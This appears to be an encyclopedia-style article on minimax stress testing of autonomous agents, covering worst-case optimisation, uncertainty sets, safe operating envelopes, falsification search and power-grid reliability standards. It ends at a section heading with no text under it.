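# Minimax stress testing of autonomous agents: worst-case search, safe operating limits and what they can assure

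## What minimax stress testing is

Minimax stress testing is a method for judging and improving the safety of autonomous agents, which are machines or programs that choose their own actions, such as delivery drones, self-driving cars and software that reorders stock for a warehouse. The test's designers set limits on the conditions beforehand, search within those limits for the conditions under which the agent performs worst, and judge the agent by how it performs under them. Ordinary tests measure performance under typical conditions instead. The word "minimax" refers to the designers' aim of minimising the maximum loss.

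Engineers describe the problem as a game between two players. The designer chooses a *policy*, the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into actions. The *adversary* chooses the circumstances the agent faces. The adversary is sometimes a real attacker, but more often it represents the weather, worn parts or a gradual change in the data that reach the agent. The designer tries to minimize the *loss*, a number that records how badly a run went in money, minutes, damage or whatever else the designers care about, while the adversary tries to maximize it.

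Designers begin with a *nominal model*, their best estimate of how the world behaves, usually a probability distribution fitted to past data. They then define an *uncertainty set* around it, the collection of disturbances, models or distributions the adversary may choose from. (Most authors call it an ambiguity set when it holds distributions.) They also set an *envelope*, the states the agent may occupy and the actions it may take. A drone's envelope might include a flight corridor, a top speed and a minimum battery charge.

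### From the average to the worst case

Most planning under uncertainty starts from the average. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, write the average-case problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_0}\left[C(\theta, x)\right]$$

Here θ (theta) is the policy, and x stands for everything the designer does not control, such as wind, demand or a failing sensor. C(θ, x) is the loss that policy θ suffers in circumstances x. P₀ is the nominal distribution, ~ means "drawn from", and 𝔼 is the expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In words, the goal is to find the policy with the smallest expected loss when the circumstances come from the nominal distribution.

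The weak point is P₀. Designers rarely know the true distribution, and, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the solution can be sensitive to errors in the estimate. A search for the lowest estimated loss tends to favour policies that look good partly because the estimate is wrong in their favour, an effect that some researchers call the optimiser's curse. The minimax problem guards against this by letting the adversary replace P₀:

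$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(P_0)}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[C(\theta, x)\right]$$

𝒫(P₀) is the uncertainty set around the nominal distribution, and ∈ means "belonging to". For each policy, the inner maximum is the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, and the outer minimum selects the policy for which this highest loss is smallest. The distribution that the adversary picks against a policy is that policy's *least-favourable distribution*, and the whole procedure is called distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximum "nature's subproblem" and treat it as the feature that distinguishes this kind of problem from related ones.

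A larger set gives a more cautious answer. If the set contains only P₀, the second formula reduces to the first. If it contains every distribution over the possible circumstances, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst case, so the problem no longer depends on probabilities. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) note in their review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the problem is then equivalent to plain robust optimisation, in which the designer minimises the loss under the worst x.

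The same formula can include the envelope if the loss C equals 1 when the agent leaves its envelope and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the probability of leaving, and the minimax problem is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case probability of leaving.

### A drone with two routes

A hypothetical drone has to deliver a parcel by either a short route across open ground or a long, sheltered one. In the nominal model, the chance of gusts is 5%.

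| Route | Loss in calm | Loss in gusts | Expected loss at 5% gusts | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 100 | 14.5 | 100 |
| Long | 25 | 30 | 25.25 | 30 |

The expected loss of the short route is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5, and that of the long route is 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 30 = 25.25. A designer who minimises expected loss therefore sends the drone by the short route, while one who minimises the worst loss chooses the long route, because its worst loss is 30 and the short route's is 100.

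Other answers lie between these two. If p is the chance of gusts, the short route has an expected loss of 10 + 90p and the long route 25 + 5p. The two are equal at p = 3/17, or about 17.6%. If the adversary can raise the chance of gusts to at most 10%, the short route has the lower worst-case expected loss, 19 against 25.5. If the limit is 20%, the long route does, with 26 against 28. The minimax policy therefore depends on the limits set for the adversary, and choosing those limits is a large part of the work.

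However, at the nominal 5%, taking the cautious long route increases the average loss by 10.75 per flight. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on what a loss of 100 represents. It probably isn't if the loss is a late parcel, but the average is a poor guide if the loss is a drone falling onto a road. Kuhn and colleagues report that robust optimisation can be too conservative for practical use because it considers only the worst scenario, and that this concern first led researchers to use sets of distributions.

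### One calculation, three uses

Solving the inner maximum with the policy held fixed is a test. An engineer takes a finished agent and searches the uncertainty set for the conditions that cause it the greatest loss. For the short route, that loss is 100, in gusts. The engineer learns how large the loss can get and which conditions to replay, but not whether another policy would do better.

Solving the whole problem is a way of designing a policy. It requires finding the worst case for every candidate policy, or at least for enough of them to lead to a good one. In the example, this takes four numbers. For a policy with millions of parameters, each design step may require a new search for the worst case.

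The third use comes after deployment. At each step the agent measures its state, and an on-board computer repeats a small version of the calculation from there. When the drone is halfway along the short route, for example, the computer works out whether the strongest gust in the uncertainty set could push the drone out of its corridor or drain its battery before it could land. If so, the computer blocks the next move and the drone switches to a more conservative behaviour. *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (2024) treats the step-by-step problem as a dynamic game between a controller and nature, in which the set of distributions nature can choose from at each step may depend on what has happened so far.

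*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses actions as well as checking them. Its planner looks a limited number of steps ahead and solves the problem again as the horizon moves forward. The constraints must hold with a required probability under every distribution in the ambiguity set. A lower-level controller provides a running bound on how far the true distribution of the system's state can lie from the nominal one, and the planner uses that bound to size the set. The paper supports the method with a proof and numerical experiments.

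A test can still be useful if its search misses the worst case, because it may find other real failures, but a run-time check that misses the worst gust lets a dangerous move through.

### Who moves first

In the minimax formula, the designer moves first and the adversary responds. Swapping "min" and "max" reverses the order, so the adversary commits to a distribution and the designer then picks the best policy against it. The swap can never raise the designer's loss, because the designer now knows the adversary's distribution.

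In the drone example, the loss is 30 whichever player moves first. If the designer moves first, the best choice is the long route. If the adversary moves first, the most damaging choice is gusts, and the designer still replies with the long route. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, calls such a game "strictly determined". In these games, when both players use their minimax strategies, neither gains by finding out what the other has chosen.

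With different numbers, the order of moves matters a great deal. Suppose a ridge route has a loss of 100 in a west wind and 10 in an east wind, and a valley route has the reverse. A designer who must choose before knowing the wind faces a worst-case loss of 100 on either route, while one who knows the wind first loses only 10. Tossing a coin between the routes gives an expected loss of 55 in either wind, even if the adversary knows the odds, provided it cannot see how the coin fell. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the order of moves stops mattering when, as in this example, each player has finitely many options and may randomise. With infinitely many options, it can matter again. Wald gives a game in which each player names a whole number and the larger number wins, so whoever goes second can always win.

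*Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) notes that randomising can improve the worst-case expected result and often makes the problem easier to compute. The coin lowers the *expected* loss to 55, but the loss on any single flight is still either 10 or 100, so randomising adds little safety if a designer cannot accept one loss of 100.

The order of play also depends on what the agent can observe. With a reliable wind sensor, the first drone can choose its route after measuring the wind, taking the short route in calm and the long one in gusts. Its average loss is then 11 and its worst loss is 30. If an attacker can fake the sensor's reading, the attacker moves last again and the worst loss returns to 100.

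For a deployed agent, it is usually prudent to assume that the adversary moves second, because the policy is fixed before the conditions arise and an attacker may have studied it. Weather isn't chosen in response to the policy, so the assumption needs a different defence there. Wald concedes that one can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximise the experimenter's risk. He argues only that, since Nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. Kuhn and colleagues add psychological evidence from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls rather than on one whose mix they don't know, even though the unknown urn may offer equal or better odds. This preference helps explain why worst-case reasoning appeals to people, but it doesn't settle how much a hospital or an airline should give up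 for it.

### Origins

Wald brought minimax into statistics. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper already defined loss functions and minimax decision rules. By his own account, he recognised in 1945 that his work was linked to von Neumann's theory of games. Wald (1949) proved in *Statistical Decision Functions* that minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions.

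Operations research, the mathematics of running supply chains, fleets and other large systems, soon adopted a version of minimax that uses probability distributions. In 1958 Herbert Scarf considered a seller who has to order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. According to *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024), Scarf found the demand distribution that would cost the seller most, then chose the order quantity that minimized this maximum cost. This is the minimax formula with the order quantity in place of the policy.

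Control engineers developed similar ideas separately. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) traces minimax control to Hans Witsenhausen's thesis. Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes later showed that the best controller splits into one part that estimates the system's state and another that acts on the estimate. H-infinity control, a standard method for limiting the effect of the worst disturbance on a machine, also has a minimax form. In optimisation, A. L. Soyster proposed replacing probabilities with a set of possible values in 1973. Kuhn and colleagues report that his approach was long neglected until several groups began to revive and extend it in the late 1990s.

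### The "Assured Autonomy" proposal

*Assured Autonomy*, the paper that supplied the two formulas, applies this older work to agents built on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or plans. Tinglong Dai, David Simchi-Levi, Michelle Xiao Wu and Yao Xie posted it in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. They argue that the more freedom an agent has, the more explicit structure it needs around it, which they call the autonomy paradox. To provide that structure, they propose an architecture with minimax stress testing as its middle layer.

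The layer below it generates scenarios, such as a run of daily demand or a sequence of power cuts. Dai and colleagues favour flow-based models, which make one random draw and then transform it into a scenario by a fixed rule. Engineers can replay any scenario from its starting draw, and they can build physical constraints into the rule, such as stock never falling below zero. The adversary uses the same generator, adjusting the transformation to find the shift that does most damage to the policy under test, rather than running through a short list of hand-written emergencies. The paper sets out a six-step protocol for preparing such a test.

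The layer above monitors the agent, restricts its actions or switches to a fallback when warning signals appear, and determines which decisions need human approval. Evidence from deployment then goes back to the layers below. According to the paper, a fixed transformation does not by itself make a system safe, and if the constraints are wrong, it can spread the error faster.

Suppose a factory supplies a distribution centre, and demand, delivery times and factory capacity are all uncertain. A policy sets how much to make and ship each period. The designer chooses the policy to minimise the worst-case expected total of production, storage and backlog costs, while keeping the chance of a backlog below a set level even under the least favourable distribution. If service worsens after deployment, the system switches to a simple restocking rule. If the problem persists, a person must authorise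 further orders.

The example consists of equations, with no results. Dai and colleagues call their article "conceptual and design-oriented". It contains no experiment of its own, so it cannot show that the layers work together or that flow-based generators find worse cases than older methods do.

The paper's closest example to established practice comes from power grids, whose operators already plan for adverse events rather than typical days. In one kind of study, engineers simulate the loss of one component, allow the operators their prescribed corrections, and then impose a second loss. In minimax terms, the losses are the adversary's moves and the corrections are the designer's reply. But reliability standards define the classes of failure in advance, so this adversary has far less freedom than the one Dai and colleagues propose.

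## Setting the envelope and the limits of the adversary

A worst-case calculation can't start until its designers have written down the agent's envelope and the adversary's uncertainty set.

### Writing down the envelope

The simplest part of an envelope is a list of hard invariants, conditions that must hold at every moment. Aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, and the current in a power line must stay below the level at which the line overheats. Dai and colleagues call such conditions structural and separate them from semantic ones, which concern preferences, labels or fairness. Shipping 120 pallets from a stock of 100 breaks a structural condition and makes a delivery plan impossible, whereas ignoring a customer's preferred hour only makes the plan worse. Dai and colleagues add that a prompt cannot enforce a structural condition on an agent built on generative AI, so something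 outside the model has to check its proposals.

Some structural conditions are facts about the world rather than rules for the agent. Stock cannot fall below zero under any policy, so that condition belongs in the scenario generator. The minimum separation between aircraft belongs in the envelope because two aircraft can violate it.

A pass/fail rule doesn't show how close an agent is to breaking it, so engineers often describe the envelope with a *margin function* g(x), which is zero or positive inside the envelope and negative outside. Here x is the agent's state, not the outside circumstances it stood for in earlier formulas. If a drone's corridor is 20 m wide and the drone is y metres from the centre line, its margin is g = 10 − |y|. At 7 m from the centre the margin is 3 m, and at 11 m it is −1 m. When an envelope has several conditions, the overall margin is the smallest of their margins.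 The designer must first put these on a common scale, since 3 m of corridor and 3% of battery charge are not comparable.

Margins describe a single moment, while many requirements concern order and deadlines. Engineers write those in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023), in *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications*, use a part of this language that covers common robot tasks, in which a robot must reach a goal by a deadline and avoid obstacles on the way. For the drone, such a specification might be

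$$\psi = \mathbf{F}_{[0,600]}\,(\text{on the pad}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,(\text{in the corridor})$$

**F** means "at some time in the interval", here within 600 seconds, **G** means "at all times", and ∧ means "and".

Each specification of this kind has a *robustness score*, which is positive if a run satisfies the specification and negative if the run fails. In the usual definition, the score for **F** is the largest margin reached during the interval, the score for **G** is the smallest margin over the whole run, and ∧ takes the lower of the two. If the drone lands 2 m inside the edge of the pad and never comes closer than 1.5 m to the edge of the corridor, its score is 1.5. If a gust pushes it half a metre outside the corridor, the score falls to −0.5. A search can use these numbers to tell a near miss from a comfortable flight. However, the score ignores how long the drone stays outside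 the corridor, so half a metre outside for one second counts the same as for a minute.

Akella and colleagues also assume that some behaviour of the system can satisfy the specification. If obstacles completely surround the goal, every test is impossible to pass, so failing one reveals nothing about the robot.

### Inside the envelope, but too late to stop

Being inside the envelope now doesn't guarantee that the agent can stay there. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the only rule in its envelope is that it must not hit the obstacle. Its margin is its distance from the obstacle. If the brakes slow the car at a constant rate *a*, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop from speed v. The car stops in 25 m on a dry road, where the brakes achieve 8 m/s², but needs 40 m on a slippery road, where they achieve 5 m/s².

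At 30 m from the obstacle, the car has not broken any rule. On the dry road it can still stop with 5 m to spare, but on the slippery road it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even with full braking. A monitor that checked only the envelope would not raise an alarm until impact.

The *safe set* excludes such states and contains only those from which the agent can stay inside the envelope whatever the adversary does. If the adversary may choose any braking rate between 5 and 8 m/s², the car is in the safe set when its distance is at least v²/10, where v is its speed. At 20 m/s it needs at least 40 m, and at a distance of 30 m it can go no faster than about 17 m/s.

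The envelope in this example is the same in all weather, but the safe set shrinks as the adversary is allowed to do more. If the adversary can also delay the brakes by half a second, the car needs another 10 m to stop. If the adversary can remove all grip from the road, no car moving towards the obstacle is in the safe set, and the only safe policy is to stay parked. Designers therefore have to choose the envelope and the adversary's limits together. No formula this short exists for a car that can also steer among moving traffic, and computing the safe set becomes a large part of keeping that car inside its envelope at run time.

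### Ranges and budgets

Akella and colleagues define a robot's environment broadly enough to include the cave it is crossing and any motor failures it has suffered. They concede that a full description of the environment could be infinitely long, so designers can let the adversary vary only part of it.

The simplest way to limit the adversary is to give each uncertain quantity a range, such as wind of up to 12 m/s from any direction. Disturbances limited in this way are called *bounded disturbances*. The adversary may pick any value in the range, regardless of its probability. The designer must also decide how often the adversary may choose. An adversary that can change the wind every second is stronger than one that must fix it for the whole flight, because it can make the wind push hardest when the drone is near the edge. Akella and colleagues favour tests that change over time because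 these might expose problems that a test with a static obstacle would miss.

Ranges give very conservative limits when there are many of them, because the adversary can push every quantity to its limit at once. A delivery robot's round might have ten legs, each taking 10 minutes normally and 14 if something blocks the path. With ranges alone, the adversary delays all ten legs, and the robot needs a battery that lasts 140 minutes. A *budget* limits how many things may go wrong together. If the adversary may delay at most three legs, 112 minutes are enough. The adversary still chooses the three legs, and the choice matters if some are more sensitive to delay than others.

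### Sets of probability distributions

Other sets let the adversary choose probabilities. A *moment set*, as in Scarf's stock problem, contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, and the adversary may choose any of them. Suppose a trip takes 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Under a bell curve, the chance that it takes 16 minutes or more is about 0.1%. In the moment set, the chance can be as high as 10%. The adversary can keep the required mean and variance while making 10% of trips last exactly 16 minutes and the rest about 9 minutes 20 seconds. Few real delays follow that pattern, which is a common complaint about moment sets.

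A *divergence ball* starts from a full nominal distribution and limits how far the adversary may reweight it. The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where pᵢ is the nominal probability of outcome i and qᵢ is the adversary's. The set contains every Q whose divergence from P₀ is no more than a chosen radius. In the drone example of the previous section, the nominal chance of gusts was 5%. A radius of 0.02 lets the adversary raise it to about 10%, and a radius of 0.14 to about 20%. The minimax choice switches from the short route to the long one at a radius of about 0.10, a number with no obvious physical meaning to the person who has to approve it.

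With this measure, the adversary can make a recorded event more frequent but can't add a new one. If the nominal model gives hail a probability of zero, the adversary can't produce hail at any radius.

In a *contamination set*, the nominal model holds most of the time and the adversary controls the remaining fraction ε (epsilon) of cases completely. Suppose an agent's mean loss is 2 under the nominal model and its maximum loss is 100. The adversary sets the loss to 100 whenever it has control, so the worst-case expected loss is

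$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 2+\varepsilon\times 100$$

An adversary that controls 1% of cases raises the expected loss from 2 to 2.98, and one that controls 5% raises it to 6.9. If the operator can accept an expected loss of 5, the same calculation shows that the agent tolerates contamination of about 3%. These results depend heavily on the maximum loss, which the operator may never have observed. If the true maximum is 200, the expected loss at 5% contamination rises from 6.9 to 11.9.

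*Wasserstein balls* measure how far the adversary moves probability, as well as how much of it. One can picture the nominal distribution as a pile of sand that the adversary reshapes, paying more for each grain the further it travels. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, use the version that squares the distances:

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\int \|x-y\|^2\,d\pi(x,y)$$

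Here π is a plan for moving the sand that turns P into Q, and the infimum, written inf, selects the plan that requires the least work. The adversary can now produce events that nobody has recorded, such as a gust slightly stronger than any in the data.

The same radius permits different attacks. If the adversary may move a shop's daily demand by a 2-Wasserstein distance of 10 units, it can raise demand by 10 units every day or by 100 units on 1% of days, since 0.01 × 100² = 10². A shop with 50 spare units copes with the daily rise but runs out on the days when demand rises by 100. Which attack does more damage depends on the loss function.

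Cheng and colleagues use a similar seller to illustrate the effect of planning for the wrong distribution. If a missing unit costs the seller four times as much as an unsold one, the best order is the 80th percentile of demand. If the whole demand distribution shifts up by 20 units, the best order also rises by 20, and a seller who keeps the old order runs short more often.

They also describe a softer limit, in which the designer subtracts a penalty that grows with the squared Wasserstein distance instead of confining the adversary to a ball. The adversary can move any distance but gains nothing from moves whose penalty exceeds the extra loss they cause. Designers still have to choose the strength of the penalty, which affects how far the adversary moves.

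### How large to make the set

Many designers look to the worst periods on record. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, drew the benchmark events for its extreme heat and cold standard from 43 years of weather data. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, FERC (2025), approved the standard but told NERC that it expected the set of events to expand to cover projections of future weather, because extreme weather is becoming more frequent and intense.

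Even if the climate were stable, 43 years would be a short record for rare events. An event with a 1% chance of occurring in any year has about a 65% chance of being absent from a 43-year record, if the years are independent.

A more formal rule is to make the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence given the data. Suppose the drone's operator has recorded gusts on 1 flight out of 20. The estimate is 5%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 22%, which is above the 17.6% at which the two routes are equal, so the cautious choice is the long route. After gusts on 5 flights out of 100, the estimate is still 5% but the limit falls to about 10%, so the cautious choice becomes the short route. Designers can build similar sets from the logs of agents that run on language models. But a confidence limit protects only against an unlucky sample. If the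 operator moves the drone to a windier city, the old flight data can't be used to set a limit there.

Where records are missing, someone has to judge which disturbances are credible. Dai and colleagues describe calibration as deciding which kinds of stress are believable and how much probability to reserve for model errors. An engineer may be able to make the first decision from experience with similar machines. The second is harder because few people have reliable intuitions about whether to reserve 1% or 5%. In the contamination example, that choice more than doubled the expected loss.

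### The price of robustness

*The Price of Robustness*, a 2004 article by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, gave the usual name to the performance a plan gives up to guard against uncertainty. Soyster's earlier method assumed that every uncertain number in a plan would take its worst value. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the designer choose a budget Γ (gamma), the number of these values that may go wrong at once. For the linear problems they studied, the plan is certain to work if no more than Γ values change. It also works with high probability if more change, provided the changes are independent and symmetric.

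The delivery robot example shows why the budget is attractive. Suppose each of the ten legs of the robot's route has an independent 10% chance of delay.

| Delays the battery allows for (Γ) | Battery life needed | Chance that the battery runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 min | 65% |
| 1 | 104 min | 26% |
| 2 | 108 min | 7% |
| 3 | 112 min | 1.3% |
| 4 | 116 min | 0.16% |
| 10 | 140 min | 0 |

The first 12 minutes of extra battery life cut the risk from 65% to 1.3%. The last 24 minutes remove a risk of only 0.16%, and few operators would pay for a much heavier battery to get them.

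These figures could also mislead. If the delays come from snow that blocks all ten legs on 10% of days, each leg still has a 10% chance of delay, but the 112-minute battery now runs out on 10% of days instead of 1.3%. The 116-minute battery also runs out on 10% of days. A budget requires little spare capacity because it assumes that failures rarely happen together, and a designer who hasn't checked that assumption doesn't know how much protection the budget provides.

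Too much caution also has drawbacks. A car that always plans for the slippery road keeps 15 m more clear space at 20 m/s than a dry road requires, so fewer cars fit on the road. People may also switch off or work around a system that stops too often, which leaves them less protected than a milder setting would.

Some published measurements of this trade-off provide stronger evidence than others. Cheng and colleagues tested it with portfolios of six exchange-traded funds, which they chose using returns from 2023 and 2024 and tested on later returns. They tried adversaries of strength 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, where a larger number lets the adversary move returns further from the nominal model. The portfolio built against the 0.1 adversary performed best, which fits the idea that a middle setting avoids making the portfolio either naive or too cautious.

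It is thin evidence, though, because it comes from six funds and one test period. The paper repeats the comparison in a stressed market by lowering every fund's daily return by 0.1 percentage points, a test its authors call deliberately simple. But each portfolio is fully invested and has no short positions, so the change lowers every portfolio's daily return by the same 0.1 points and would hardly change their ranking. A shock that hit some funds harder than others would have tested robustness better.

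### Six steps from rules to triggers

Dai and colleagues arrange these choices into a six-step protocol. The hypothetical example below applies it to emergency departments, one of the settings they discuss.

1. Define the invariants and the mission loss. No ward may take more patients than it has staff to treat, and the loss might be hours of waiting, with more weight on the sickest patients.
2. Identify plausible kinds of shift. More patients may arrive, they may be sicker, treatment may take longer, or all three may happen together.
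3. Choose the shape of the uncertainty set. A Kullback–Leibler ball would make recorded surges more frequent, while a Wasserstein ball would also allow surges larger than any on record. The paper lists moment sets and "event-wise" sets as further options. An event-wise set could have separate limits for ordinary weeks and epidemics.
4. Calibrate the size of the set on past periods of stress, such as the hospital's worst winters.
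5. Tune the trade-off between caution and performance by comparing, for example, the cost of extra nurses with the reduction in the worst-case wait.
6. Tie run-time triggers to the calculated bound. If waits exceed the worst case that the model allowed for, the hospital restricts what the scheduling agent may do or calls in a person.

The last step needs care because the bound usually applies to an average. One very bad night doesn't show that the model is wrong, but several weeks above the bound suggest that conditions have left the uncertainty set.

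Steps 4 and 5 can also conflict. If past winters fix the size of the set, there may be little left to tune, and if managers shrink the set because nurses are expensive, the historical calibration no longer supports the result. Dai and colleagues recommend reporting the nominal and worst-case results side by side, so that managers and regulators can see how much caution is being added, but they give no rule for how much is enough.

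### Electricity grids

For decades, grid planners have worked with written limits, or budgets, on the adversary. In their shorthand, N is the number of components in service. An N-1 rule requires the grid to survive the loss of any one listed component. An N-1-1 rule covers the case from the previous section, two losses with operators making corrections in between.

The North American version is NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, TPL-001-5.1. According to Texas RE (2024), which monitors compliance in Texas, the standard became enforceable on 1 July 2023, with extra time for plans to fix certain weaknesses in protection equipment. It was still the current standard in November 2025, when Kang (2025), an engineer at the Texas grid operator, gave a talk on the new rules for extreme temperatures, *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*.

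The standard lists the adversary's options in a table. For a single loss, the adversary may remove a generator, a transmission circuit, a transformer, a device that supports voltage, or one pole of a direct-current line. The grid must remain stable, equipment must stay within its ratings, and failures must not cascade. With some exceptions, planners may not meet these conditions by cutting off customers whom the failed equipment didn't serve.

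When components fail one after another, the rule depends on which ones fail. If a generator fails and another component fails after operators have readjusted the grid, the limit on cutting off customers still generally applies. If both failed components are transmission circuits or transformers, planners may disconnect customers to keep the rest of the grid running. The standard therefore relaxes the envelope as the adversary grows stronger, which is one way to limit what is sacrificed for robustness.

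If the second component fails before operators have readjusted the grid, the standard classes the two failures together as an *extreme event*. Other extreme events include wildfires, hurricanes, a successful cyber attack and the loss of a large gas pipeline. Planners must study the extreme events they expect to be most severe, but the grid doesn't have to withstand them. If a study shows cascading failures, planners must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less harmful. But if the grid fails an ordinary planning test, they must produce a corrective plan, which may involve new lines, new equipment or different operating procedures.

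Planners also don't have to simulate every combination of losses. A grid with 1,000 components has 999,000 ordered pairs of losses, and NERC lets planners select those they expect to be most severe, provided they record their reasons. They must also repeat some studies under different assumptions, such as higher demand or a delayed power station. The changes must be large enough to stress the system "within a range of credible conditions". A failure in only one of these variations doesn't by itself require a corrective plan. The process therefore relies on expert judgement at several points, but other engineers can inspect the reasons behind it.

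Severe weather strains these rules, just as snow defeats the delivery robot's budget. A cold spell can raise demand and disable many power stations at once, so the failures are neither few nor independent. Kang presents TPL-008-1, the standard for extreme temperatures, as a response to a gap in TPL-001-5.1. It uses the benchmark events from the 43 years of weather data. Planners must assess their grids against extreme heat and cold at least once every five years, and must write a corrective plan if the grid falls short in certain cases. If that plan involves cutting off customers, they must also consider and document alternatives.

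ReliabilityFirst, another of the regional bodies that monitor compliance, reports in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) that the standard took effect on 1 April 2026. The duties phase in over five years. FERC estimated that the paperwork would take 266 planning bodies about 16,900 hours a year, excluding any new lines or power stations. It also acknowledged that planning alone will not eliminate the risk from extreme heat and cold.

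## Searching for the worst case

Once the designers have written down the envelope and the adversary's limits, an engineer can search for failures while keeping the agent's policy fixed. A search program picks a set of disturbances, simulates the agent under them, measures how close the agent came to breaking its specification, and uses the result to pick the next set. It stops when it finds a failing scenario or runs out of computing time. Engineers call this *falsification*, because one failing run disproves the claim that the agent always meets its specification.

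A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove the claim. Formal verification can, because it checks every path through a mathematical model of the system. But Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that exhaustive methods struggle with large systems, so engineers often simplify the model or check only part of it. A simulator only has to compute the next state from the current one, and it can run the agent's real software.

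*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification from the related tasks of finding the most probable failure and estimating how often failures of any kind occur. A single failing scenario is little evidence of how often the agent will fail in service.

### Why random runs miss failures

Testing an agent many times under conditions drawn at random from the nominal model works badly when failures are rare. If a drone fails on 1 flight in 100,000, a tester who simulates 10,000 random flights has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

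Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested two trained agents, a simulated humanoid and a simulated driver, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They showed that random testing could miss the agents' failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computing power as training had.

Their alternative used weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often. A program learned from those failures which conditions were dangerous, and the testers then concentrated on similar conditions for the finished agent. They found failures in minutes to hours rather than days, and they corrected for the biased choice of conditions when estimating the failure rate. The shortcut depends on the finished agent sharing some of its predecessors' weaknesses. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, the earlier failures are little help in finding it.

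### Following the robustness score

Most falsification programs use the robustness score from the previous section, which is positive when a run meets its specification and negative when it fails. Suppose a drone flies for a minute and the adversary can set the wind's strength and direction every ten seconds, so it has twelve numbers to choose. Trying every combination of ten values for each number would take a trillion runs, or about 32,000 years at one run per second.

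A search program tries far fewer wind patterns. It might start with a random pattern that leaves the drone 4 m inside its corridor, then change the direction of one gust slightly and find that the margin falls to 3 m. It keeps that change and tries another, continuing until the margin drops below zero and the drone leaves the corridor. If it kept only changes that reduced the margin, it could get stuck at a near miss that no small change makes worse. Simulated annealing, one of the methods Lee and colleagues review, avoids this by sometimes accepting a change that increases the margin.

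Such programs treat the agent as a *black box*, which means they can test it by observing its behaviour without access to its code. However, many of them treat the whole minute of wind as a single choice and ignore the order in which things happen. Other programs build a tree of reachable states and extend it towards new ones. This requires a measure of the distance between two states, which is hard to define when a state mixes metres, degrees and software modes.

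Wabersich and Toussaint (2015), in *Automatic Testing and MiniMax Optimization of System Parameters for Best Worst-Case Performance*, describe the search as a contest between two optimisers. A min-agent chooses the environment e in which the robot performs worst, while a max-agent chooses the robot's settings θ:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{e}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{performance}(\theta,e)\right]$$

The maximum and minimum have swapped places because the formula measures performance instead of loss. With the settings fixed, the min-agent is a falsifier.

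Wabersich and Toussaint designed their method for systems whose performance varies from run to run even in the same environment. Both agents use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model estimates how the system will perform in an untried environment and how uncertain that estimate is. The min-agent then tries the environment where performance could plausibly be lowest. The researchers demonstrated the method by choosing a planning algorithm for a pick-and-place robot and by tuning a controller that balances a triple pendulum upright.

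### The worst failure and the most likely one

A program that minimises the robustness score looks for the most severe failure within the adversary's limits, but that may not be the failure the operator is most likely to meet.

Suppose a drone is 8 m from the edge of its corridor, and a gust pushes it sideways each second. The pushes are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. For simplicity, the drone doesn't correct its course, and reaching the edge counts as a failure. The adversary has four seconds. The likelihood column gives the log of each pattern's probability density, omitting a constant that all three share.

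| Push in each second | Where the drone ends up | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 m | 4 m outside | −18 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 m | At the edge | −8 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 m | At the edge | −32 |

If the adversary can push the drone by at most 3 m each second, the worst failure is the pattern in the top row. The most likely failure is four pushes of 2 m, which has a probability density about 22,000 times higher than the worst one's. A single very large gust would also take the drone to the edge, but it is far less likely than either.

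Searching for the worst failure matters most when an attacker chooses the conditions, because the attacker has no reason to prefer likely ones. It is also safer when nobody trusts the probabilities, or when damage grows steeply with distance outside the corridor. Engineers often want the most likely failure instead when the hazards are weather and ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues point out that some failure is nearly always reachable on a road, since an oncoming car can swerve across at the last moment. Adding probabilities to the search helps engineers set such cases aside and concentrate on failures they can expect to see.

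But identifying the most likely failure depends on an accurate nominal model. If strong gusts tend to follow one another, four pushes of 3 m may be much more likely than the bell curve implies. The most likely path can also be a poor guide to the total risk, because thousands of slightly less likely paths may together account for most failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

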